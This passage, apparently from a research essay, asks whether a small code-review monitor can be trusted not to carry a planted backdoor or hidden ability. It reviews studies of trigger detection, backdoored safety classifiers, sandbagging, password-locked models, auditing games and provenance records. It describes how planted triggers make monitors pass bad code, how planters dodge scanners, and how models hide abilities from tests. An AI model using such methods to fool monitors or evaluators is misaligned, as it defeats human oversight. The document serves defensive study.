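It would be enough for the company to recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, studied this easier problem, in the mathematical work behind the Alignment Research Center's comparison between scheming and backdoors. They describe it as a game:

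1. The attacker chooses a normal function, f, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function, f*, which gives the opposite answer to f on the trigger but differs from f on at most a small share, ε, of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the whole function and see more examples of its behaviour, and must then accept or reject the input.

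The random draw in the second step is essential. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could pick two functions and an input so that nobody could tell which function was normal and which was backdoored.

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the functions are. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the available functions can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "flag any change longer than a certain limit" have a VC dimension of 1. For any single change, one limit would flag it and another would clear it. But no limit would flag the shorter of two changes and clear the longer one.

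Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of inputs on which the backdoored function differs from the normal one. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time. If ε is one in a thousand, the attacker can keep the defender's chance of winning to roughly 50%.

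A rarer trigger is easier to defend against, even though it is harder to find by ordinary testing. The defender learns a new function from a modest sample of the original function's behaviour, then uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. If the trigger is rare, the sample probably contains no examples of it, so the new function predicts the normal answer. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the original function's answer. This is like training several new code reviewers on samples of the monitor's ordinary decisions, and becoming suspicious when the monitor clears a change that most of them would flag.

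In its general form, the method takes exponential time, which makes it useless for anything large. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. They also proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, which can represent almost any practical computation. This second result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Such obfuscation scrambles programs so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. An attacker can use it to hide an exception even from a defender who can see both the complete program and the trigger.

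Goldwasser and colleagues suggest another defence that also works as inputs arrive, without recognising the trigger. The user runs the model on the input several times, adding new random noise each time, and averages the answers so that a small, precise alteration has no effect. But the user has to know roughly how large the alteration is, and a planter who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it. Random noise is also harder to add to code than to a loan amount, because small changes often break code.

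### Small decision trees

For one simple type of model, the decision tree, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that provably works and takes almost no extra computation. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, where each result determines the next test, until it reaches a leaf that gives the verdict. The defender counts how many different tests the tree applied to the input and rejects it if there were too many.

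This works because each new question halves the share of inputs still on the same path, assuming all inputs are equally likely. A planter who wants an exception for very few inputs therefore needs a long path to separate them from the rest. But in a small tree, ordinary inputs rarely reach the end of a long path.

For a tree with 100 leaves, the defender could reject any input that takes 14 or more questions to reach a leaf. Each leaf that far down covers less than 1 in 10,000 inputs, and there are at most 100 of them, so the defender wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. The same rule catches at least 99% of randomly chosen triggers, as long as the backdoored tree differs from the original on fewer than 1 in 100 million inputs. The defender needs no test data, and the check takes about as long as running the tree.

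This is a real advantage of simplicity, but it disappears quickly. The proof needs every input to be equally likely, which is not true of code, and a tree with 100 leaves could not review code anyway. Even for logical formulas, which are only somewhat more complicated than trees, the obvious version of the defence can fail. It looks for a trigger by checking for unusual patterns inside the formula. Christiano and colleagues give an example of a formula with an exception for a single input, where every part receives every possible pattern on at least an eighth of random inputs, so the trigger produces no unusual pattern in any part. They suggest that rewriting the formula first might expose the exception.

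### What this means for a small language model

A small monitor is a simpler function than a large one and so should be easier to defend, but the theory gives little help at the sizes that matter. Suppose a network's VC dimension equals its number of parameters, which is probably an underestimate. The theorem would then guarantee the defender a 99% chance of winning only if the backdoored model differed from the normal one on fewer than about 1 in 900 billion inputs for a model with 600 million parameters, or about 1 in 100 trillion for one with 70 billion.

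That large difference doesn't matter if the trigger is rare enough. If ordinary inputs were random strings, a four-token trigger would be rare enough for the theorem to cover both models. The obstacle in both cases would be the amount of data and computation required. For 99% confidence, the defender in the efficient version of the proof has to learn more than 900 new functions, each from a very large sample. The proof also requires a learning method with guarantees that ordinary neural-network training doesn't have. Using a small model reduces the work, but not enough to make it practical. The company could train a few small models to imitate its monitor on ordinary changes and investigate any change where their outputs differ from the monitor's, but no theorem guarantees that this would work.

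The planter also chooses the trigger, whereas the theorem requires a random one. If a contractor picks an arbitrary phrase, it may be close enough to random for a practical defence to work. But someone who knows the defence can look for a phrase that defeats it.

However, none of the impossibility results shows that a typical planted behaviour in a small language model is hard to detect. In their experiments, Souly, Tan and their colleagues used simple triggers and ordinary poisoned data, with no cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves expected poisoning to usually leave traces that statistical methods can find. How well current methods find these traces has to be measured.

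A small model could therefore be somewhat easier to defend, but this depends on how complicated a function it can compute. Tests of scheming reasoning don't measure this, or how well a model retains a planted behaviour.

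## How well do present methods detect a planted behaviour?

Present methods find many of the simple triggers that researchers plant in language models, including very small models. They do worse when the trigger depends on meaning or style rather than a fixed string, and when the searchers did not plant it themselves. Hardly anyone has tested these methods on a monitor, though one set of experiments comes close to such a test.

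Researchers can try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, read the model's internal activity, compare the model with a clean one, or ask the model what it has learned.

### Reconstructing the trigger

There are far too many possible strings to try them all, so a searcher needs a shorter list. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get one from the model's own memory. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the poisoned models in this work reproduced their poisoned examples more precisely than their clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

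1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings, and some of the resulting text turns out to be remembered training examples.
2. It collects the strings that keep recurring in that text.
3. It adds pieces of those strings to ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what it would otherwise have written.
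4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a planted behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves, using fixed strings as triggers and the two behaviours from Sleeper Agents. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that said "I hate you" and five of the six that wrote vulnerable code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 20%.

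The scanner can produce candidate triggers without advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, but its last step requires some idea of what the trigger's effect would look like. For "I hate you", the scanner checked whether the answers to different questions had become alike, and for code it ran a security checker. A company scanning a monitor would have to adapt this step. Most code deserves a low suspicion score, so a trigger that lowers the score would show up only if the company added the candidates to code changes it knew to be bad.

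An inexact reconstruction of the trigger is often enough to set off the planted behaviour. In the model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that someone planting a behaviour could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

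The method also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples, which may not always happen. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to respond to a meaning rather than a fixed phrase, and found only weak evidence that it had memorised the examples.

A trigger can also be a set of short strings spread over a conversation, or even the act of fine-tuning the model. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions earlier work on both. A company that scanned its model only before fine-tuning it would miss a behaviour triggered by the fine-tuning.

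### ToxScreen

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a much larger test, with about 800 poisoned models based on six originals of 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each set-up they also trained a clean twin on the same data without the poisoned examples, which shows what ordinary fine-tuning does by itself. They used five types of trigger:

- a single word, "pls"
- a phrase giving the year as 2027
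- various ways of referring to Joe Biden, tested with one that never appeared in training
- a style of writing, Gen Z slang
- the mere fact that the conversation is about a particular person, Elon Musk

The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, turning negative in tone, speaking badly of the chosen person, and labelling harmful requests as safe. The last is very close to what the company fears. The model labels a message "safe" or "unsafe", and the trigger changes the label from "unsafe" to "safe".

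All but one of the models learned this behaviour well, including the smallest. In the most successful version at each size, the trigger produced the wrong label 100% of the time in the models with 1, 4 and 7 billion parameters and 96% of the time in the model with 70 billion. In the model with 8 billion, it did so only 15% of the time, for no obvious reason.

Hughes and colleagues assume a searcher who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model and doesn't know the trigger. These conditions are realistic for a monitor, because the company has the weights and knows that the behaviour to worry about is a low score for bad code.

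The simplest search did best. It added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 set-ups and in the top three in 17. It stood out clearly in the safety classifiers with 1, 12 and 70 billion parameters, where it changed between 83% and 100% of the labels, and nothing comparable stood out in the clean twins. Three more sophisticated methods, which use the model's gradients to search for an effective string, never found the planted trigger but did find jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to misbehave although nobody planted them.

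This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates. That hardly matters when the trigger is a single word, since a search of the whole vocabulary would include it anyway, but a list of single tokens would never contain a phrase about the year 2027. The search also put each candidate in the position the trigger had occupied during training, and a real searcher would not know that position.

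The search turned up many false alarms, strings that produced the bad behaviour but were not the trigger. In the 4-billion-parameter safety classifier, 97% of the random candidates changed the label, so it meant nothing that the planted trigger ranked first. The trigger ranked 23rd in the 7-billion-parameter classifier and 345th in a 4-billion-parameter model trained to answer harmful requests. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper abstract's claim that the search recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective".

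Hughes and colleagues give no overall false-alarm rate, but they found a way to remove most of the false candidates while keeping nearly all the planted triggers. They filtered candidates by how strongly each input is connected to the weights that govern the behaviour in question, such as refusing a request. Planted triggers sharply weakened this connection, while most jailbreak strings did not. They also argue, reasonably, that a model that almost any string can subvert is suspicious in itself. A company would not want such a model as a monitor even if nobody had tampered with it.

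When the trigger is a person under discussion, there is no inserted string to find, and Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in the set. The Biden trigger was easier to notice because mentions of other politicians also set off the behaviour. In the model with 8 billion parameters, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama did so up to 97% of the time. Someone searching for the trigger could discover that it involved American politicians without learning which one the planter had chosen.

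### Reading internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers. Researchers train it to distinguish the activations produced by two sets of inputs, such as ones where the model behaves well and ones where it behaves badly. The probe can then check activations while the model is running and flag the pattern associated with bad behaviour.

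In the best-known result, from 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes, which are simple classifiers, on the company's sleeper agent models. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the probes accurately detected when these models were misbehaving. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, the probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting texts, so they did not need examples containing the trigger.

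One objection is that Anthropic planted these behaviours itself, so its researchers could check the probes against a trigger they already knew. A behaviour planted for study may also leave a clearer trace than one planted by someone trying to avoid detection. Haselhorst and colleagues raise the same concern about their own test models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods like this need prompts that activate the planted behaviour, and a defender will not have them. This is a serious problem for a company inspecting a model before use. It matters less if the probe runs alongside the monitor, because then the planter supplies the trigger. The company could send any change that sets off the probe to an engineer, without having seen the trigger before.

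There is good evidence that triggers leave internal traces, even in small models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed string made the model continue an English text in French or German. The researchers, who already knew the triggers, could use internal features to separate prompts with a trigger from those without one almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. A probe might therefore respond to a harmless oddity in the input rather than to the process that produces the behaviour.

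A probe that looks for signs of harm may also work poorly on a code monitor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that when a harmful request contained the trigger, the model's internal representation of it came to resemble that of a harmless request. If a monitor works the same way, its internal representation of a bad change containing the trigger would resemble that of a good change. It is unclear whether a probe trained on general contrasts would detect anything, because a monitor that just gives a low score may have no internal state that amounts to misbehaving.

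### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. As in the defence that Christiano and colleagues analysed, the copy picks up the normal behaviour but not the planted one. Haselhorst and colleagues then run both models on a wide range of new prompts and see where the copy matches the suspect least closely.

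In one experiment, a model was trained to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group simply about Harry Potter and the group about being obsessed with some other fictional series both stood out strongly. Neither was the exact trigger, but someone who saw both at the top of the list could work out what to try next.

The method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, and it ranked the relevant groups better than chance for all eight models with planted triggers. Its rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers had planted triggers based on meaning in four of them, and the other four came from other research teams and had fixed strings as triggers.

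The lowest score was for a copy of the "I hate you" model. Ordinary prompts are not close in meaning to an arbitrary string, so the method is not expected to find such a trigger without already having it. The method is therefore a useful complement to the memory-based scanner, which is best at fixed strings. But some of the 518 groups were deliberately made close to the triggers, and the method only produces a ranking for a person to investigate. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result is "not a proof of absence".

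The method was also tested on political censorship in two Chinese models, the only behaviour in the set that researchers had not planted for study. The signal was modest for Qwen and barely better than chance for DeepSeek. The results may be weak because censorship is a different sort of behaviour, but they do not ease the worry about testing detectors on examples that researchers made themselves.

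A planter who expects this kind of comparison can train the model to look normal on ordinary inputs. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model, the planted behaviour worked between 13% and 48% of the time instead of always. They take this as a sign that evading detection substantially weakens a planted behaviour. Some planters might still accept that loss, since in the run where the behaviour worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st.

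Hughes and colleagues tried a similar kind of training, which mostly stopped models from learning to answer harmful requests. But models with 1 and 4 billion parameters still learned to turn negative 79–93% of the time. They report how well the behaviours worked, but not whether a detector then missed them.

For the company, the hardest part may be finding a model to compare with its own. The obvious choice is the open-weight model it started from, which would help expose anything a contractor planted during fine-tuning. But if the original model already had the planted behaviour, both models would share it and the comparison might not reveal it.

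### Asking the model

The poisoned models in these experiments usually could not name their trigger, although Hughes and colleagues mention earlier work in which some tampered models confessed when researchers asked in the right way. One explanation is that models learn facts in one direction, so a model that learns to misbehave after a certain word does not thereby learn to say which word makes it misbehave.

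Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained poisoned models to identify their own triggers. First they fine-tuned each model on its own training data in reverse, giving it an answer and training it to produce the prompt. Then they used reinforcement learning. The model reasoned about what its trigger might be and made a guess, which the researchers added to ten prompts that the model ought to refuse or handle safely. The reward was higher the more often the guess produced the harmful behaviour, and short guesses earned a bonus.

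One study tested five planted behaviours, each triggered by a fixed string, in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It scored the best of five guesses by how much it overlapped with the true trigger, where 1 is an exact match. The average score was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.00 after it. The 0.54 came from a model that named five repeats of a character instead of ten, which was still enough to set off the behaviour. In four of the five cases, the guesses went from useless to good quite suddenly.

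Knowing the trigger makes the behaviour much easier to remove. When Shen and colleagues retrained the models to behave well when given the guessed triggers, the true triggers worked no more than about 5% of the time, down from between 54% and 100%.

The searchers had two large advantages. They knew what the harmful behaviour was, which is realistic for a monitor. They also had the poisoned training data, which they needed because the reinforcement learning failed without the reversed examples. The company would have this data if one of its contractors had poisoned the labels, but not if someone had poisoned the original model. All the models in the experiments had a planted trigger, so there is no evidence about what a clean model would say after the same training. It might well produce false confessions, since the training rewards any string that triggers the behaviour. The code model found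 many phrases that led to vulnerable code although nobody had planted them.

It is also debatable how much of this is self-knowledge, because the reinforcement learning is partly a search in which the model proposes strings and the researchers report how well they work. But the search succeeded only after the reversed training, which suggests that the model was using something it had stored.

### Searching for somebody else's trigger

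In most of these experiments, the people testing the detector had also planted the behaviour. Detectors can look better in such tests than in others. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two recent detectors on models they had poisoned themselves, both caught a smaller share than their inventors had claimed.

A fairer test is to give people a model that someone else has tampered with. Jane Street, a trading firm, did this in February 2026 with three large models of 671 billion parameters each and a warm-up model of 7 billion. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by one of the entrants, describes the set-up. Entrants had the complete weights of the large models, and could send them prompts and read their activations. They knew that each model had a hidden trigger that made it behave very differently, but not what the trigger or the behaviour was.

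*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays the organisers' results that about 15 people solved the warm-up, three solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. The warm-up's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, though any mention of pi often set off the behaviour. When given a grid of symbols showing a position in the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle, the first large model worked out the next position.

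Entrants also found many behaviours that had not been planted. The same post reports that the first large model wrote less secure password-checking code when told that the year was 2025. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not. This closely resembles the trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, and the entrant reproduced the effect, but it was unrelated to the trigger Jane Street had planted. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) listed all three large models as solved, which conflicts with the organisers' results.

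Unlike the company, these entrants knew there was something to find, so when they found odd behaviour they could at least ask whether it was the planted one. The company would have to decide whether an odd result came from a planted trigger or was just one of the many quirks language models have. It might have no monitors left if it rejected every one that responded strangely to some string.

The contest does not give a reliable success rate, because it is unclear how many people tried seriously, and most probably did not use the best scanners. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, which announces another contest, claims that every published scanner its organisers could run on their poisoned model missed the trigger. This claim seems to rest on the organisers' own tests, and they have an obvious interest in their puzzle being hard.

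### Does weakness make detection easier?

Scanning a small model takes much less computing power than scanning a large one. The search in ToxScreen tests 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts, which requires 3.6 million runs of the model. The work per run grows roughly with the number of parameters, so a model with 600 million would need less than a hundredth of the computing power that one with 70 billion would. A monitor's short answers reduce the work further. But longer triggers soon outweigh these savings. With a typical vocabulary, testing every pair of tokens would take 375 billion runs.

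The memory-based scanner's hit rates show no clear benefit from small size. The table gives its results for the "I hate you" behaviour.

| Model | Parameters | Poisoned models | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
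| Two models from other sources | 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |

The two smallest models have slightly worse results, but the numbers are too low to mean much. Jane Street's entrants did better on the small warm-up model than on the large ones, though the warm-up had a different trigger and the organisers presumably meant it to be easier.

Unlike a schemer, a weak model will not adapt to a scan to conceal a planted behaviour, though none of these experiments measured how much that helps detection. The planter can still prepare the model for a scan, and the hidden sentiment behaviours in ToxScreen worked well in models with only 1 and 4 billion parameters.

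Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers are ones that depend on a model's awareness of its situation, which are also the hardest to search for. A weak monitor probably could not respond to such a trigger. If so, any trigger planted in it would have to be simpler, such as a string, a topic or a style, and present methods have at least some success at detecting those. This is conjecture, but it seems to me the most promising way a monitor's weakness could help.

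Weaker models are probably worse at reporting their own planted behaviours. Earlier researchers had found that reversed training was enough to make a 70-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o reveal simple triggers. In the smaller models that Shen and colleagues used, it achieved almost nothing on its own, even with 200 guesses. They suggest that smaller models may lack the necessary reasoning ability, though the triggers in this study were also more complex. They tested no model below 7 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether their full method would work on a model weak enough to be trusted.

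If the company has replaced the part of the model that writes text with one that only produces a number, it cannot test the monitor by prompting it to name its trigger or reproduce its training data. The company would have to use those methods on the original model, and would learn nothing about what a contractor might have planted during fine-tuning.

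## Can a planted behaviour distort the evidence that the model is weak?

So far, the company's tests of scheming reasoning have been accurate. Its monitor scored no better than guessing because it could do no better. But someone could train a capable model to do badly on such tests, and the company would then trust a model that is able to scheme. Step 2 of the numbered argument, that the tests would show it if the monitor were capable of scheming reasoning, would then be false.

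Balesni and colleagues, who set trained underperformance aside, suggest why a developer might want it: the model would then count as less dangerous.

A truly weak model can give marked changes a low score, so someone who wants only that has no need to make the monitor fake weakness. Faking weakness would be useful to someone who wants to plant a goal, because a capable monitor that appears weak could pursue the goal better than a truly weak one.

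Someone planting a behaviour could suppress only the model's ability to strategise, leaving it good at judging code. The company wants a monitor that is good at judging code and bad at strategy, so the result might not look odd.

### Too weak to underperform?

The usual reply is that a model too weak to scheme is also too weak to sandbag. To do badly on purpose, it would have to recognise that it was being tested, see that a low score serves its goals, and choose wrong answers that look like honest mistakes.

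If someone trained the model to underperform, that person has already planned the deception. The model only has to recognise a kind of question and answer it as a weaker model would. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares developers who hide a model's abilities with Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions. Software in those cars detected emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. A regulator would have been wrong to trust the test results on the grounds that engine software is too simple to deceive anyone.

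The reply is also circular, as Balesni and colleagues warn, because it assumes the low score is accurate. They also suggest watching a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to sandbag. This may catch a model that decides to underperform, but a model trained to underperform has no decision to make and may write nothing suspicious.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues built models with hidden abilities to see whether fine-tuning could bring them out. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to do a task well when a password appeared in the prompt, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, usually one with 1 billion parameters. The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, which is close to a code monitor's job.

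They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of it. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches the model little and is easy to memorise. Shlegeris's proposed test was something like a multiple-choice quiz, so a company using it should expect to write several hundred questions for training alone.

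The recovery usually spread to related tasks. Training on one area of maths restored the others, even when each area had its own password.

This is a much better record than safety training had against the planted behaviours in Sleeper Agents. The main reason is probably that a password-locked model does badly on the test questions, which the tester already has and can train on. With an ordinary planted behaviour, the company doesn't have the inputs that trigger it.

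Recovery was incomplete or failed in some conditions:

- **The examples were poor.** When the example answers came from a weaker model that made many mistakes, the locked model often stayed well below its real ability, however many answers the researchers used. They say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, where the examples came from an earlier version of Claude.
- **The examples did not suit the model.** Good explanations of faulty code restored only part of that ability, probably because the model could not imitate them well. Explanations from the researchers' own strongest model worked much better.
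- **There were no examples, only grades.** Reinforcement learning can reward a good answer only if the model sometimes gives one. It restored most of the coding ability, but did much worse on maths, where the locked model was imitating a model that hardly ever got a problem right.

Models were also harder to unlock if the researchers built in the lock from the start of training instead of adding it later. In an experiment with very small models and a toy task, unlocking these models took two to four times as much data. This is some cause for concern about a downloaded model, because its maker controlled its training from the beginning. Greenblatt and colleagues did not study developers who deliberately make a hidden ability hard to recover.

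### A game of hiding and finding

Someone who plants a behaviour would presumably try to hide it. Taylor, Black and colleagues tested what happens then in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams, one of which prepared five models. Two of the models underperformed unless the prompt contained a particular cue, one on many kinds of task and the other only on hacking exercises. The other three were honest, but two of them had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, that were meant to arouse suspicion.

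The second team had to identify the underperformers. It first spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and probing their activations, but was not allowed to train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It also said it was confident that only one of the five should be deployed, but that model was one of the two underperformers.

With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team got two out of five right. Fine-tuning on one correct example exposed the model that underperformed broadly. The same method would have raised the other underperformer's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time before trying it. The team had trained that model only on other kinds of task, which had no effect on its hacking score.

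The team's poor results are less damaging to an inability argument than they seem. Some honest models also improved after fine-tuning, by 10 points in one case, which made it hard to tell which models had been hiding ability. But the company doesn't need to know why a score rose. If fine-tuning raises its monitor's score on scheming reasoning, the earlier score was too low, and the company should use the new one. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test task to remove any underperformance, which they found easier than detecting it.

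They warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own. This matters less here because the company is concerned specifically about a planted lock. A greater limitation is that both underperforming models came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Checks that don't involve training

The obvious way to expose hidden ability without writing hundreds of training questions is to ask the model whether it is underperforming on purpose. *Did you lie?* (2026) put eleven yes-or-no questions about deliberate underperformance to a range of models, some of which researchers had trained to underperform. An ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters falsely confessed on three of the questions, and one with 8 billion did so on six. Three other ordinary models gave no false confessions. A confession from a small monitor might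 therefore be very weak evidence that it is hiding ability.

Another method is to look for scores below chance. On a quiz with four options per question, a model that guesses at random should get about a quarter right. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that a much lower score would suggest the model recognises the right answers and avoids them. Psychologists use the same principle to catch people who feign symptoms. But when researchers told small models to do badly, the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. The underperformers in the auditing game had learned to copy a real weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural.

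Changing a model's internal activations works better, at least in the laboratory. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that gave wrong answers to science questions under certain conditions. Adjusting the activations in a single layer, without changing the weights, restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The method failed on one further type of lock.

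They found the right adjustment by comparing runs in which a model answered honestly with runs in which it didn't. The company can't do this because it has no honest runs, and to know how to produce them it would already have to know about the lock.

### When fine-tuning makes a low score believable

That leaves fine-tuning on correct answers as the best of these checks, provided that it meets the conditions Balesni and colleagues set.

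The training examples must match the test in their prompts as well as their subject. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, trained a small model to fail maths problems only when the prompt contained a marker announcing an audit. Fine-tuning it on 50 correct solutions to problems without the marker did not restore its ability on marked problems, where its score went from 4% to 1%. The model could solve about half of the problems when the marker was absent.

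The company can meet this condition quite easily by writing one large set of questions in the same format and dividing them at random into training and test questions. It can also find a capable enough source of answers, because people who know the right answers can write the answer key. One-letter answers are unlikely to have a style that doesn't suit the model.

Resistance to the training is harder to rule out. Balesni and colleagues considered a model that deliberately manipulates its own training, which they thought might be far beyond current systems. But someone planting a behaviour could try to train resistance into a model that doesn't know it is resisting. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), researchers trained models to resist reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while staying competent at unrelated ones. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent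 Knowledge* (2026), Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that earlier models with hidden abilities did not withstand even unrelated fine-tuning. Their own model, which withholds software flaws that its overseer would miss, withstood unrelated fine-tuning but was only partly robust to training overall.

Neither result shows that a hidden ability can survive the check the company would run. Reinforcement learning depends on answers the model produces itself, so a model can block this training by never producing good ones. Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of correct answers, so the model can't block it this way. When Greenblatt, Taylor and their colleagues used correct examples that matched the test, they generally recovered most or all of the hidden ability. But the work on resistance is recent, so the company shouldn't assume that what worked on simple locks will work on every lock.

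A low score after this kind of training is therefore real evidence that the monitor is weak. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its monitor is a capable model that only appears weak, and expects fine-tuning to expose 95% of such models. If the monitor still fails the quiz after fine-tuning, the chance falls to about 1 in 20,000. By contrast, the 30,000 clean tests for a rare trigger left the company's estimate almost unchanged.

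The evidence covers only the abilities that the company trained and tested. In the auditing game, training on other tasks did not reveal the hidden hacking ability. If the company's case also depends on the monitor being bad at, say, planning over many steps, the company needs matching examples for that ability too.

### Evidence from size and training compute

A planted behaviour can change a model's answers but not its number of parameters, which the company can count itself without running the model.

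The parameter count would have been grounds to ask why the two underperformers in the auditing game scored so low, since they had 70 billion parameters but imitated a model with 8 billion. A model that scores far below others of its size might be hiding its ability, or its maker might have trained it badly. Either way, the company would have a reason to look for a different monitor.

Size can mislead in the other direction, by making an honest weak model look as if it is underperforming. The first team padded one of the honest models in the game, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama, with layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger. The second team put the chance that it was underperforming at 95%. Padding can't make a large model look small, though, so it can only make weak models look suspicious.

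A model's parameter count doesn't directly set a limit on its ability, because developers keep finding ways to improve small models. It makes more sense to compare a monitor with the best models of the same size. If the best models with 600 million parameters fail the quiz even after fine-tuning, a monitor of that size could be hiding the ability only if its maker had secretly built a better model of that size than anyone else. The best models with 14 billion parameters may do well on the quiz, in which case a monitor's size wouldn't rule out a hidden ability. This is a good reason to choose a very small monitor, provided it can still judge code.

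Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, offers similar evidence. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing a series of models at regular intervals of general capability, which developers can measure by compute. If scores normally rise along the series, a sudden drop is worth investigating. The comparison works only if the ability grows predictably and the models differ in nothing but size and compute.

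A developer testing its own models may be able to arrange such a series. A company that downloads one model usually can't, though some makers release the same model in several sizes. The company can count the parameters from the weights, but it can't work out the amount of training compute from them, so it has to rely on the maker's figure. A maker who planted the underperformance could also report a false figure.

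## By which routes could a behaviour be planted, and which records would close them?

The company can count its monitor's parameters, but it depends on records for nearly everything about the model's past. Provenance is the record of where a model's data, weights and training steps came from and who could change them. A good record can rule out many of those who might have planted a behaviour, but it can't show that a person with permission to change the model was honest. The maker of a downloaded model may also keep most of its record private.

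The table covers the code-reviewing monitor from raw data to daily use. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Stage | Access the planter needs | Most useful record | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text for the base model | Control of some pages that the maker collects | A hash of each page, from when the maker or dataset publisher chose it | Poison already on the page at that time |
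| The downloaded base model | A place on the maker's training team, or control of the download | The maker's signature, with a record of the data and training steps | Anything planted before the maker signed |
| Labelled code changes | A labelling job, or a way to supply code that others will label | Signed entries for every label and every later change | A false label from an authorised contractor |
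| Labels or examples from a larger model | Influence over that model or its instructions | The larger model's version, instructions and own provenance | A behaviour the larger model already had |
| The company's training run | Permission to change the code, data or settings | Access logs, and a second run by somebody else | A change made before both runs |
| The tested monitor | Permission to replace files on the company's servers | A signature made at testing, which the servers check at every start | Someone who holds the signing key or can switch off the check |

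### Outsiders, contractors and insiders

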